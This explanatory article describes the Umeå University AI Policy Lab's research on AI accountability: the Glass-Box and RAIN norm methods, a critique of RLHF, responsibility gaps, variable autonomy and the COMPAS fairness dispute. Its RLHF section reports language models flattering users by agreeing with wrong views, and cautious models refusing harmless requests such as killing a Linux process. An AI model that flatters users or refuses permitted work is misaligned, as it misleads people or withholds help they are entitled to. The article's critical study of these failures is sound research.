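# Umeå University AI Policy Lab: research on the accountability and governance of AI systems

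## The lab, its researchers and its idea of responsible AI

The AI Policy Lab is a research centre at Umeå University in northern Sweden. Its staff study how laws, policies and organisations should govern artificial intelligence (AI), and they advise policymakers. Virginia Dignum, the university's professor of responsible AI, directs it. The lab grew out of an older group at the university called Responsible AI, which is also the name of a research field. Much of both groups' work concerns cases in which an authority or a company uses software to help make a decision about a person, the decision goes wrong, and nobody is sure who has to explain it or put it right.

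### How the lab began

Umeå University (2024) announced the start of the lab on 18 January 2024, while the European Union was still completing its AI Act. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a private Swedish research funder, pays part of the costs. According to the announcement, the lab would study how AI policy and social change affect each other, give expert advice on regulation and compliance, and run workshops and training for policymakers, researchers and the public. It would have a permanent research staff and offer short fellowships to people from the university's other faculties.

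Dignum came to the subject through her first job, developing an AI system in 1986 to plan subsidised housing in Lisbon, according to *Leading the way for ethical AI*, a profile of her by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. The system once suggested giving a family a house that was already occupied, which taught her that a system is only as good as its data. She received a doctorate in AI from Utrecht in 2004 and later sat on expert panels of the EU, UNESCO and the United Nations.

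The Responsible AI group, which belongs to the Department of Computing Science, has a longer record than the lab. Umeå University's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page lists projects going back to 2019. They include AI Glass Box (2019 to 2024), which gave its name to a method for judging a system by its inputs and outputs; RAIN (2020 to 2021), on linking values to practice in organisations; and AEQUITAS (2022 to 2025), on fairness. The lab did not replace the group. They are in the same department and share some researchers, so the division between them is not sharp. Roughly, the group builds methods and the lab adds the policy work. The Wallenberg foundation also funds work outside the lab's own budget, through a research programme that has supported both Dignum's theoretical writing and doctoral work in the group.

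### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

All of this research uses three words that Dignum set out in a paper from Delft University of Technology, before moving to Umeå. As an example, suppose a city uses an AI system to allocate subsidised flats, and the system rejects a family's application.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify that refusal to the family, and to face consequences if it was wrong. Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, links accountability to answerability, blameworthiness and liability. She also asks that the explanation follow from the algorithms and data that produced the decision, including the values and social norms the system applied. The family would need to learn more than a score, for example that the system prioritizes years on the waiting list over overcrowding.

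In the same paper, responsibility means being in charge, or being the cause of a success or failure. Dignum wants a clear chain linking each decision to the user, the owner, the manufacturer and the developer. In the example of the flat, these include the caseworker who passed on the refusal, the city that bought the system and the firm that built it. Transparency means that data, processes and results are open, so an outsider could inspect the records and the ranking rule and find the error.

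The definition of responsibility is flawed because it conflates being in charge with being the cause, and a machine can cause an outcome without being in charge of it. In 2017, Dignum accepted that a learned model that cannot explain its decision is therefore "not accountable but responsible", since one can point to it as the cause. In her later work, she drops this causal sense and treats responsibility as a duty of the people and organisations that build, deploy or use a system, which never passes to the machine.

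In the paper, Dignum also sorts systems by how the decision is made, which affects who is accountable and responsible. Under human control, the caseworker decides and is accountable and responsible, provided the system gives her enough information when she has to step in. Under what Dignum calls regulation, the system's surroundings rule out the bad choice in advance, as when a database blocks the offer of an occupied flat, and the institution is answerable. An "artificial moral agent" would weigh the values itself and explain its choice in moral terms, and in 2017 Dignum was willing to place accountability and responsibility with such a system. Dignum holds that neither is possible when the choice is made at random.

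That last claim seems too strong. A city council that allocates flats by lottery can explain why it chose a lottery, and residents can vote it out. The council is accountable for that choice, even though nobody is accountable for the result of the draw. Similarly, people can be accountable for choosing to use an artificial moral agent, even if nobody is accountable for its decisions. Dignum's thinking next moved in roughly this direction, from the decision itself to the choice to automate it.

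### Ethics by design, in design and for design

Dignum's book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes three things people may mean by "ethical AI". Ethics *by* design gives the system some ability to reason about right and wrong. Ethics *in* design covers the methods engineers and regulators use to examine a system's effects on people while they develop and assess it. Ethics *for* design governs the conduct of the people involved through professional codes, standards and certification. In the housing case, the first would have the software weigh one family's need against another's. The second would have the city work out with tenants what a fair ranking is before anyone writes code, and the third would bind the developers to a code of conduct.

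*Responsible Autonomy* is largely about ethics by design, and it gives good reasons to doubt that this approach is enough on its own. Dignum asks what machines built on different moral theories would do in the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. A consequentialist machine, which judges acts by their results, saves the larger number. A deontological machine, which judges acts by rules, consults traffic law and perhaps human rights. A machine built on virtue ethics, which focuses on the character and motives of the agent, does nothing, because a virtuous agent does not deliberately harm. All three machines give priority to the same value, and changing that value also changes the answers. For example, a self-driving car that ranks pleasure highest will tend to protect its passenger, while one that ranks benevolence highest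 may protect pedestrians.

So a person has to choose the ethical theory and rank the values before the machine can deliberate. A designer must also decide how far ahead the system computes the consequences of an act, because they have no natural end. Dignum does not reject moral machines in this paper, but she pairs them with Design for Values, a family of methods for recording which values a system serves and how each technical requirement follows from them. By 2022 she was writing that ethics by design had "a very technosolutionist ring to it", meaning that it treats a social problem as one that technology can fix.

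### Why responsibility stays with people

Dignum (2022), in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI as a sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. The paper compares an algorithm to a recipe for apple pie: the pie depends at least as much on the ingredients and the cook. Likewise, what an AI system does depends on its data and on the choices of the people who trained and selected it, and it keeps running only because other people label data and maintain it. On this view, the most important questions are about power: who decides which decisions to automate, whose data the system learns from, and what standing the people it affects have.

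The argument about responsibility is that people make AI systems for a purpose, and those who make them have the power to decide on their use. Ethical AI therefore adds to people's responsibility instead of transferring it to the machine, because they must answer both for what the system does and for having used it in that setting. The city would still be responsible for refusing the family, even if a computer produced the decision.

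This is persuasive up to a point, but it relies on a claim about control that Dignum's own papers make hard to accept. Both the 2017 and the 2022 paper describe AI systems as "fully under the control and responsibility" of their owners or users. The 2017 paper also says that systems that learn may act in ways nobody can always direct or predict. If so, "full control" cannot be a factual description. It makes more sense as a rule that whoever puts a system to use must answer for what it does, foreseeable or not, much as a dog's owner answers for a bite. Such a rule may well be right, but it needs its own defence, because the caseworker at the end of the chain may have had no real chance of catching the error. Philosophers call the worst version of this problem a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly or practically be held responsible.

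The other half of *Relational Artificial Intelligence* is more ambitious and less finished. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, classifies AI by whether it thinks or acts, and whether it does so like a human or rationally. Dignum objects that all these categories treat AI as a lone reasoner. She grants that the rational model is simple, applies widely and yields testable predictions, but argues that it suits situations where the information is available and the goal is known, whereas people mostly act on habit, convention, snap judgement and relations of power. She would add "change" to thinking and acting, to cover how a system and its surroundings affect each other. She draws on feminist ethics and on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person's identity rests on ties to others. In *AI*, a set of lecture slides, Dignum (2025) repeats the contrast between AI,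 which optimises on preferences, and people, who hold inconsistent beliefs and pursue goals that seem incompatible.

The paper's most concrete rule comes from medical ethics and permits breaching an ethical principle when doing so is more likely than not to strengthen communal relationships. It isn't obvious how this would help with the flats, since a neighbourhood might get on better if the city turned newcomers away. Dignum does say that no individual's rights outrank another's and that everyone in a community deserves a hearing, which rules out the crudest reading, but she gives no procedure for weighing these rights against communal relationships. This is a position paper with no system or experiment behind it, and she says there are no simple approaches. The sociotechnical argument and the group's practical methods do not depend on this half of the paper.

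Dignum returned to the human side of AI in her book *The AI Paradox* (2026), and the university's news item about it quotes her call for "a more mature conversation about AI". Her latest account of *AI* is in slides for a lecture at a winter school in Umeå in March 2026. She argues that AI is not artificial, because people build it for a given purpose, many people's labour sustains it, and it uses up natural resources. She also argues that it is not intelligent, because it works by correlation and cannot think morally or tell the possible from the impossible. The claim that AI is not intelligent is the weaker one, and the part about telling the possible from the impossible is hard to reconcile with what AI systems could do by 2026. The case for human responsibility doesn't depend on that claim, because somebody would still have bought the housing system and switched it on, however clever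 it became.

### The researchers

The lab's staff have an unusual mix of backgrounds for a computing department. Petter Ericson, a staff scientist, has a background in the formal description of structured data and, according to Ericson's Umeå University page, is also interested in ethics, music and how society and technology affect each other. The other staff scientist, Tatjana Titareva, researches AI in education, policy, leadership and governance, according to Titareva's Umeå University page. Rachele Carli is a postdoctoral researcher who also belongs to the Responsible AI group. According to the Tech Policy Press profile *Rachele Carli*, she studies the social, legal and ethical effects of highly interactive AI, particularly how such systems leave people open to deception and manipulation. Jason Tucker works on the politics of AI and health. According to his Umeå University page, he is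 an adjunct associate professor at the lab, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies, and editor-in-chief of the AI Policy Exchange Forum (AIPEX), where the lab publishes policy papers.

Leila Methnani, one of four doctoral researchers with a clear place in this work, studies explainable AI. Umeå University's staff page lists Methnani as a research student. In *About*, Methnani describes an interest in both the techniques for producing explanations and how social interactions shape the effect of explanations in practice. The publications in Methnani's *PhD Research* include a framework for evaluating counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for a decision to change. For example, a family might learn that it would have got a flat if it had one more child. Other publications deal with variable autonomy, where control passes back and forth between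 a person and a machine. Dignum co-authored several of the publications.

Mattias Brännström works on fairness and AI safety, and published an AI safety paper with Dignum in 2022. Umeå University lists him as a doctoral student on leave from a post as research engineer. Bertilla Fabris, a doctoral student and member of the lab, studies public healthcare. According to her university page, she uses agent-based modelling to find inefficiencies and improve the rules around critical care. This method simulates many individual actors to observe the combined effect of their behaviour. The university's staff pages list no supervisor for Methnani, Brännström or Fabris.

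Julian Alfredo Mendez has the best-documented project. In *Making Fairness Actionable*, his thesis for the licentiate (a Swedish degree partway to the doctorate), Mendez (2024) asks how to turn an idea of fairness into something a computer can check. Dignum supervised the thesis, with Andrea Aler Tubella and Timotheus Kampik as co-supervisors. His Umeå University page lists him as a research engineer, and he describes himself there as a PhD candidate.

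The thesis uses bank loans to show why the step is hard. Alice and Bob have similar credit scores, incomes and work histories, so individual fairness requires the bank to approve both or neither. Group fairness compares approval rates, so if the bank approves 60% of applicants born in even years, it should approve about 60% of those born in odd years. Both rules sound reasonable, but they can conflict, because evening out the rates between groups may mean treating two similar people differently. Mendez does not try to settle which rule is right and leaves that choice to whoever runs the bank. He developed a formal language, Soda, for writing such definitions precisely enough to compare them, and, with colleagues, a framework for checking particular cases against them.

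## Turning values into rules that can be checked

By 2022, governments, companies and professional bodies had published more than 600 guidelines, strategies and policy recommendations on AI, according to Dignum's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence – from Principles to Practice* (2022). Ethics guidelines from around the world tend to name the same five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but they differ widely on what those principles require. A bank that promises to be fair may still not know whether fairness means lending to a particular applicant. Since 2019 the Responsible AI group has worked on turning values into norms, and norms into something that a person or a program can check.

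### What checklists leave out

Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Governance by Glass-Box*, object that statements of principle often fail to explain how to interpret a value in a concrete application. They also note that one action usually affects several values, improving some and harming others. A bank that asks applicants whether they plan to have children will judge the risk of a loan more accurately but intrude on their privacy, and a list that includes both fairness and privacy doesn't help the bank choose. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), who are outside the group, reached a similar view in *Operationalising AI ethics*. They counted more than 80 ethics guides by mid-2019 and found the theory too abstract to be much use to people who design AI systems.

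A checklist is more concrete than a list of principles because its questions are about a particular system. The European Commission's assessment list has more than a hundred questions. In a chapter of *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2023), edited by Chetouani, Dignum and colleagues, Leila Methnani, Mattias Brännström and Andreas Theodorou use an invented company to show what such a list can miss. In their example, Swedish army veterans build a hiring system and remove all text about disability to prevent it from discriminating on that ground. Students play the company's staff and outside critics, and assess the system with a checklist. They then learn that the system has rejected Helena, a well-suited applicant who uses a wheelchair. It had learned from the veterans' records that an interest in sport indicates a good fit, and Helena had not mentioned any interest in sport.

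The chapter treats this as an example of a proxy, a harmless-looking fact that stands in for a protected one. The example is a little muddled, since many of the veterans also use wheelchairs, and sport may be standing in for a military background instead. It is also a teaching exercise written to make a point, so it isn't evidence of how often checklists fail. But it illustrates a real weakness, because the developers could have truthfully answered "yes" when asked whether they had removed data about disability.

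There is still a good case for checklists. They need few resources, prompt someone to examine the system, and leave a written record of who did so and what they concluded. Stahl and Leach (2023), in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, tried out the Commission's list and concluded that assessment before deployment can help to identify and address problems, especially alongside other methods. Dignum also accepts that developers benefit from step-by-step assessment tools. She and three colleagues wrote a shorter list that grades how mature a system is instead of asking for a yes or no. The group mainly objects to checklists that people complete once and then forget.

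### The Glass-Box method

Glass-Box is the group's first detailed alternative. It belongs to Design for Values, a family of methods that trace each technical requirement back to a value and have developers decide whether an algorithm, the user or a regulator will weigh the values. Aler Tubella and colleagues add a way of checking the result from outside. They accept that the inside of a system may be impossible to inspect because the model is too complex, the vendor is protecting a trade secret or the data are private. They point out that human decisions are opaque too, and that we regulate those with audits and contracts.

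The method has two stages, interpretation and observation. Interpretation starts with a value, such as privacy in a mortgage application. The bank and others concerned agree on the norm that customers must give the bank the information they already give the tax agency, and nothing more. The link between norm and value takes the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a raised hand counts as a bid at an auction but as a request to speak in a classroom. For this bank's mortgages, disclosing only what the tax agency already receives counts as respecting privacy. In logical notation, this is C : X ⊑ Y, where ⊑ means that the class X falls inside the class Y.

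Next, the developers turn the norm into a requirement on the system's inputs or outputs. In this case, the software accepts only the fields that appear on a tax return. Each level exists for the sake of the one above it. The software rejects other data to follow the norm, and the bank adopted the norm to protect privacy. An engineer can read this hierarchy downwards to learn what to build, while an auditor or a customer can read it upwards to learn why a requirement exists and dispute any step that looks wrong.

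In the observation stage, someone checks whether the system meets the requirements, by formal proof, simulation or monitoring in use. This works only if a machine can verify the norm at any moment, quickly and with few resources. If every input and output stays within the limits, the bank can say that the system respects privacy as the bank has defined it.

### Testing the mortgage rules

The paper's main example is fairness in mortgage lending, which Aler Tubella and colleagues divide into fairness between bank and customer, fairness between customers, and fairness over time. For the customer, they suggest that a loan is affordable, and the bank should grant it, if the monthly payments are below 30% of expected income. This rule doesn't stop the bank from lending to a rich customer whose payments exceed 30%, because plenty of income would remain. For the bank, they suggest lending if the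 loan is below 70% of what a forced sale of the property would bring. For fairness between customers, they suggest that people in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes no more than $100 apart, should get the same decision on loans no more than $5,000 apart.

Each of these norms sounds sensible, but together they can require the bank to lend where the affordability norm alone would not. Suppose, with figures that are not in the paper, that several applicants of the same age want the same loan, at $915 a month. One earns $3,100, so the payment is 29.5% of income and the bank must lend. Another earns $3,000, which raises the payment to 30.5%, so the affordability norm creates no duty to lend. But the two incomes are only $100 apart, so the similarity norm requires the same decision for both. An applicant on $2,900 is similar to the one on $3,000 and must also get the loan, at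 31.6%. Eleven $100 steps down from the first applicant lead to an income of $2,000, at which the payment takes almost 46%. If there are enough applicants to fill the gaps between incomes, the bank must lend to everyone.

This happens because the first and last applicants in a chain can differ widely even if each is similar to the next, but if each gets the same decision as the next, they all get the same decision. A bank could obey both norms by approving every application, so the norms don't contradict each other, but no bank could run that way. Fixed income bands would stop the chain, but they would treat two people differently because they earn a dollar either side of a boundary. It would probably be better to let small differences in income lead to small differences in terms, such as the interest rate.

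Aler Tubella and colleagues say they don't claim these norms are the best ones, so the chain doesn't refute their method. In one way it supports the method, because nobody could have found the problem in a promise to "treat customers fairly". But it shows that somebody has to check what the norms imply together, as well as checking the system against them. The paper comes close to this when it proposes future work on which systems could satisfy a given Glass-Box.

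Interest rates pose a different problem. A ceiling of 1.5 times the central bank's rate works in ordinary times, but when that rate falls to zero, the bank has to lend at zero interest. A ceiling of the central bank's rate plus two percentage points avoids this, but may be too loose to guarantee much fairness. Someone therefore has to keep norms up to date, and the paper doesn't settle who should do it.

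Some norms are also much harder to check than others. A monitor needs only one application to check the 30% norm, but the similarity norm requires data on many applicants from the same period and region, and comparing each decision with every earlier one soon becomes very slow. A neural network trained on past decisions may treat similar people alike most of the time, but it is hard to verify that it always stays within a set margin.

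The largest limit is that staying inside the box does not guarantee that a system adheres to the value, although the paper's abstract says it does. Later the authors say, more accurately, that meeting the requirements approximates compliance. In Helena's case, the hiring system met the norm "No text about disability may enter the system", which is a good Glass-Box norm. Only a further norm on outputs, such as a comparison of rejection rates, could have revealed the problem, and someone would have had to think of adding it.

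The 2019 paper does not describe a working Glass-Box or an experiment, and it lists the technical implementation and a formal language for the requirements as future work. In 2022 Dignum still described the framework as something her group was developing. Other researchers have built parts of what it needs. The 2021 survey *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* covers two projects, one of them on fairness, that let programmers write value-related rules in a special language and have the computer check them as the program runs. So the checking is feasible for narrow rules, but choosing the rules and keeping them coherent is harder.

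### RAIN: norms an organisation can reuse

*Let it RAIN for Social Good* (Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum, 2022) describes two more problems with Glass-Box. Experts must repeat the interpretation for every new application, and different experts may reach different results. Glass-Box also covers only what a machine can measure, whereas many failures come from how an organisation buys, documents or supervises a system. RAIN (Responsible AI Norms) is meant to solve both problems by storing the interpretation in a form that others can reuse.

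Every norm in RAIN links a value, a stakeholder and a feature of the system or its setting. To build a collection of norms, an analyst takes a policy such as the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI and splits its broad values into single concerns. Privacy, for example, becomes the right to privacy, data protection and data governance. For each problem in the policy, the analyst records whose interests are at stake and which feature must be present for it to arise. One resulting norm is that handling personal data can threaten data governance with respect to end users. The analyst then goes through the remaining combinations of value, stakeholder and feature, looking for problems that the policy doesn't mention.

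Brännström and colleagues illustrate this with a public body that wants to buy a voice-controlled home system for elderly care. The system has six relevant features, including remote processing of recordings, humanlike speech, vulnerable users and control of a stove. The assessors answer only the questions these features trigger. They find that the stove is secure and the system supports several languages. They also find that it sends recordings elsewhere to collect marketing data, which the care service doesn't need, and that its humanlike speech may mislead vulnerable users. The buyer rejects the system. The developer now knows to process the recordings in the home first and then make the speech less humanlike.

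The system scored well on national safety standards, but under RAIN a good score in one area can't make up for a bad one elsewhere. Within each category, the overall score is the worst individual score. Brännström and colleagues chose this rule to prevent "ethics washing", in which a company does something minor well to distract from a major failure. But a system with one serious fault gets the same overall score as a system with ten, so a buyer also needs the detailed results, which RAIN can break down by stakeholder or feature.

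RAIN reduces the need for expertise less than the paper suggests. Its two procedures for building the collection are written as algorithms, but both depend on a person noticing that a feature threatens a value. The home system's six features, four groups of stakeholders and three parts of privacy make 72 combinations to consider for privacy alone. In the paper, a collection "covers" a policy once a further pass adds nothing new. But a team that overlooked a problem the first time may well overlook it again, so this test measures the team's consistency more than the collection's completeness. The benefit of RAIN is that experts do the work once, and a small town without an ethicist can then use the collection.

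It is hard to say how well RAIN works in practice. Umeå University's project page announces field tests with industrial partners and other organisations in the Nordic countries. Brännström presented a working demonstration at a seminar in December 2021, according to the university's notice *RAIN*. The 2022 paper still lists field testing as future work, and Methnani, Brännström and Theodorou wrote in 2023 that the tests were under way. None of these sources gives results. In a useful trial, two teams would assess the same system separately with RAIN and compare their scores, and a third would use an ordinary checklist to see whether RAIN finds anything more.

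### Language models and human feedback

This approach works best when a system does one job. A mortgage system takes in a form and puts out a decision, and a program can test both. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can take in and produce almost any text. A program can still enforce some norms, for example by blocking a reply that contains an identity number or stopping an AI agent from making a payment above a limit. But there is no simple test for whether a paragraph of medical advice is careless. The operator could use another model to assess the advice, but would then have to show that its assessments are reliable. The formula "X counts as Y in context C" also requires a specific context, which a general-purpose model lacks.

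AI companies mostly use a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank a model's answers. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. In a cheaper variant, an AI system does the ranking. The usual aim is for answers to be helpful, harmless and honest. Unlike Glass-Box, RLHF doesn't require people to write the norm down, since raters only have to recognise which answer is better.

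Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest*, think this omission is a serious mistake. Four of the seven authors work at Umeå, including Petter Ericson of the AI Policy Lab. They don't dispute that feedback has improved language models, but they argue that it falls far short as a way to make AI safe and ethical, partly because each of the three words rests on unstated choices that nobody has defended.

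To rate answers for "harmlessness", raters choose the less harmful of two, so the chosen answer may still be harmful. One widely used prompt is to pick the answer a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would give, but a polite answer can do harm and a wise one can be blunt. Raters also judge text in isolation, while many harms depend on who uses a system and for what.

"Helpful" and "harmless" are in tension. A model trained to be cautious may refuse to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. It may also refuse to tell a story about a trans person, which can do harm by treating the subject as shameful. Helpfulness can also turn into flattery. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which both people and reward models preferred answers that matched the user's views over correct ones. Training on such preferences rewards a model for agreeing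 with users even when they are wrong.

On honesty, they argue that language models cannot reason and have no insight into their own workings, so a model's expressions of doubt only imitate how people write. The flat denial that models can reason is no longer tenable, but the criticism depends only on a model's stated confidence sometimes differing from its chance of being right, and on raters often failing to notice. The paper cites an experiment in which raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

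The authors also ask whose values the raters represent. Even raters from around the world have reason to give the answers their mostly American employers seem to want, and their preferences stay fixed in the model while societies change. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that reasonable moral disagreement is a special problem for any method that gathers values from a crowd. The main problem for accountability is that nobody can trace a bad answer back to a norm. A customer can't dispute thousands of unpublished rankings the way they could dispute a 30% rule.

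No direct reply to the Umeå critique seems to exist, but alignment researchers conceded some of it in advance. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called the three words a pragmatic definition. They admitted that their techniques were "just scratching the surface" of honesty, and that they were already meeting the limits of human feedback and needed other methods. They hoped for a working standard that researchers could test on real systems and improve. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) offers a stronger defence, which is that "helpful" is difficult to specify formally but people's ratings can approximate it. In other words, feedback captures judgements that no one knows how to write down, and a Glass-Box cannot be applied to those at all.

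This defence works well for tone, clarity and relevance, but badly for decisions that people may need to contest and are owed a reason for, such as whether they get a loan or a flat. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, further training can also remove RLHF's safety effects fairly easily. A check on outputs would still work after such training because it sits outside the model.

In a 2024 preprint, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues called value alignment "an impossible task" from a purely technical point of view. The 2025 version is milder and presents RLHF as one measure to use alongside others, such as rules for the institutions that run a system and a say for the people affected. It also suggests letting raters see the later consequences of an answer before they judge it.

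Both versions recommend that developers stop building very large general-purpose models and turn to smaller ones with limited purposes. The reason comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote of a "curse of flexibility": when software can do almost anything, nobody can specify what it should and shouldn't do. This is a good argument for limiting what a system is used for, but a weaker one for limiting the size of the model. A bank could use a large model for mortgage decisions alone, restrict its inputs and check every decision against written norms. The bank would then have a specific context, and the size of the model would matter much less.

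## Who answers for automated decisions, and fairness in public services

A written norm helps people show that a decision about them was wrong, but they still need someone to explain the decision and correct it. In public services it is often hard to say who that is, because several people and organisations each control only part of the decision.

### How a responsibility gap arises

In the housing example, suppose the system ranks the family too low because it learned from old records in which caseworkers paid little attention to overcrowding. The developer used the city's records and built what the contract specified. The city chose the system but never saw how it weighs a case. The caseworker signed the refusal, but saw only a score and had forty other applications to get through that day. Each can truthfully say that someone else controlled part of the process.

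Perhaps one of them could have caught the error, for example by comparing the rankings with a sample of cases that experienced staff had judged by hand, and it was merely unclear whose job that was. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and better contracts, records and job descriptions can do a lot to reduce it. But it is also possible that nobody could have foreseen the error, even with reasonable care. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn will cause some harms of this kind. On his view, it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does, and they lose that ability as the machine changes its own behaviour.

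Dignum's rule that responsibility stays with people is largely compatible with Matthias's argument. His argument is strongest for blame, which seems to require knowledge and control. The duty to explain a decision, correct it and pay compensation requires neither. A city can owe a family a flat even if nobody at city hall is to blame. So Dignum can accept that sometimes nobody is to blame and still insist that the city answer for the decision. But her view doesn't justify blaming the caseworker just for being the last person to handle the file.

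The public seems to agree only partly with Dignum. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (2025) reports that citizens hold public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person, but assign them more responsibility when they developed the algorithm themselves than when an outside firm did. An agency that wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to buy its systems rather than build them. In Dignum's view, buying a system should not change the agency's responsibility, because the agency still chose to use it.

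Some known failures in Sweden look more mundane than the ones that worry philosophers. *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025) includes a chapter on a miscoded algorithm that Gothenburg used to place children in schools. *When justice is blind to algorithms*, from the research centre SCDI, summarises a case study of automated decisions in public school administration, which found that organisations ignored the harm their system was doing. The researchers call this "organizational ignoring" and argue that it helps to turn such systems into black boxes. If so, the systems are opaque partly because people don't look inside them, which advances in explainable AI won't fix.

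### Why a human supervisor is not enough

Many guidelines try to close the gap by requiring human oversight. In *Let Me Take Over* (2021), Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues argue that a person's presence does not amount to control. A person who approves every decision slows the system down and may not know enough to disagree with it. A supervisor who steps in only when necessary has to keep track of what the system is doing, and will step in too rarely if she trusts it too much or too often if she distrusts it. If the system normally runs alone, people lose the skills they need to take over when it fails.

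Methnani and colleagues use a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, and its decisions must be traceable to a person who knows they are responsible and accepts it. The situation of the caseworker with forty applications meets neither condition, because she can't tell whether the score took overcrowding into account, and nobody told her she was answerable for the ranking.

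They propose variable autonomy, in which control can pass between people and the system while it runs. Designers first decide whether the system's permission to act, its tasks or its access to information can be transferred, and who can make the transfer. In some designs only a person can do so, while in others the system can also hand over control, for instance when the operator is under extreme stress or the system's confidence is low. Designers then set the conditions for a handover, which may prevent or correct an error, and decide what each person needs to know at that moment. In the housing case, the system might rank routine applications but pass unusual ones to a named caseworker, who would see what had lowered the family's ranking and have the authority to change it. A developer looking for the fault would need different information.

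Methnani and colleagues apply the idea to Apple's credit card, for which Goldman Sachs supplied the lending system. Some husbands received much higher credit limits than their wives, even where the wife had the better credit score. Customers who complained were told that an algorithm had made the decision and that there was no way to challenge it. They also had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination, but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints. Apple's representatives couldn't explain the decisions because they couldn't see how Goldman Sachs's system worked.

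Once the regulator intervened, the companies gave reasons for each decision. Someone had been able to explain the decisions all along, so this was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. The companies had not made it anyone's job to tell the customers. Variable autonomy would have required them to assign that job before launch, but an ordinary appeals office with access to the records would have required the same. Waiting for complaints can also miss some of the customers affected. The wives could see that something was odd because they could compare their limits with their husbands', but a single woman with the same low limit would have had nothing to compare it with and no particular reason to appeal.

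Variable autonomy is better suited to robots, where an operator may have to take the controls within seconds. Methnani and colleagues expected it to bring transparency, since nobody can take over a system without knowing what it is doing. Three years later, Methnani and three co-authors, including Dignum, surveyed the robotics research in *Who's in charge here?* (2024). They found that it mostly overlooked transparency and explainability or did not consider them explicitly, which counts against the earlier expectation. The survey warns that a badly timed handover can cause errors, conflicts over control and frustration, and can lead people to stop using the robot. It recommends that designers work out who needs what explained, why and in what form, given the team's mission.

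*Let Me Take Over* contains no experiment and leaves measurement to future work. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) set out to test whether the approach provides the intended control. For public decisions, a useful test would give caseworkers some rankings with deliberate errors and count how many errors they correct with and without the extra information.

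*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) examines how AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could themselves take part in accountability. Cranefield and Oren are at Otago and Aberdeen, not Umeå, but their analysis helps to show which parts of accountability a machine could take over. In the account they adopt, accountability has three phases: someone reports what they did, the other party questions them, and that party then reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction. A housing agent could tell the family why it ranked them low, answer their questions and correct its mistake. But if the family has spent a year in unsuitable housing, any compensation has to come from the city or its supplier. The city would still have a duty to answer for the decision, though such an agent would make that duty easier to carry out.

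### COMPAS in seven parts

Holding anyone to account is harder when the two sides disagree about whether the outcome was unfair. *ACROCPoLis* (Aler Tubella, Coelho Mollo and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to lay out such disagreements. Ten of its eleven authors were at Umeå. Its main example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants, and Northpointe, its maker, rejected the accusation. The framework divides the dispute into seven parts.

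| Part | What it covers | In the COMPAS dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | People, groups and institutions that make the decisions or live with them | Northpointe, policymakers, judges and defendants |
| Context | The setting, including existing inequalities | ProPublica stresses the effect of racism on arrests and convictions; Northpointe stresses that courts are short of resources |
| Resources | Whatever the process gives or takes away | Freedom, bail money and social status; public money for courts and prisons |
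| Outcome | The decision and its effects, on one person or on many over time | Bail and prison terms; a higher rate of false positives among Black defendants |
| Criteria | Whatever drives the outcome, intended or not | Data about defendants, sentencing guidelines, and how judges use the score in practice |
| Power | Each actor's ability to affect the process | Judges can ignore the score; officials can limit its data; Northpointe plays down its own control |
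| Links | Important connections between the other parts | Race and false positives go together, although both sides say race should not be a criterion |

### How both sides could be right about the numbers

ProPublica checked whether people arrested in Broward County, Florida, faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants and 23.5% of the white defendants as medium or high risk. These are the false-positive rates. Northpointe replied that the score was about equally reliable for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, about 63% of the Black defendants and about 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS flagged went on to reoffend.

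Both sets of figures are correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 how they depend on each other:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags.

Suppose a score has a PPV and TPR of 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The score flags 300 of them, and because they make up 60% of everyone flagged, it flags 500 people in total. The other 200 are false positives, or 40% of the 500 people who will not reoffend. In the second group, 400 people will reoffend. The score flags 240 of them and 400 people in total, so 160 are false positives, or about 27% of the 600 people who will not reoffend.

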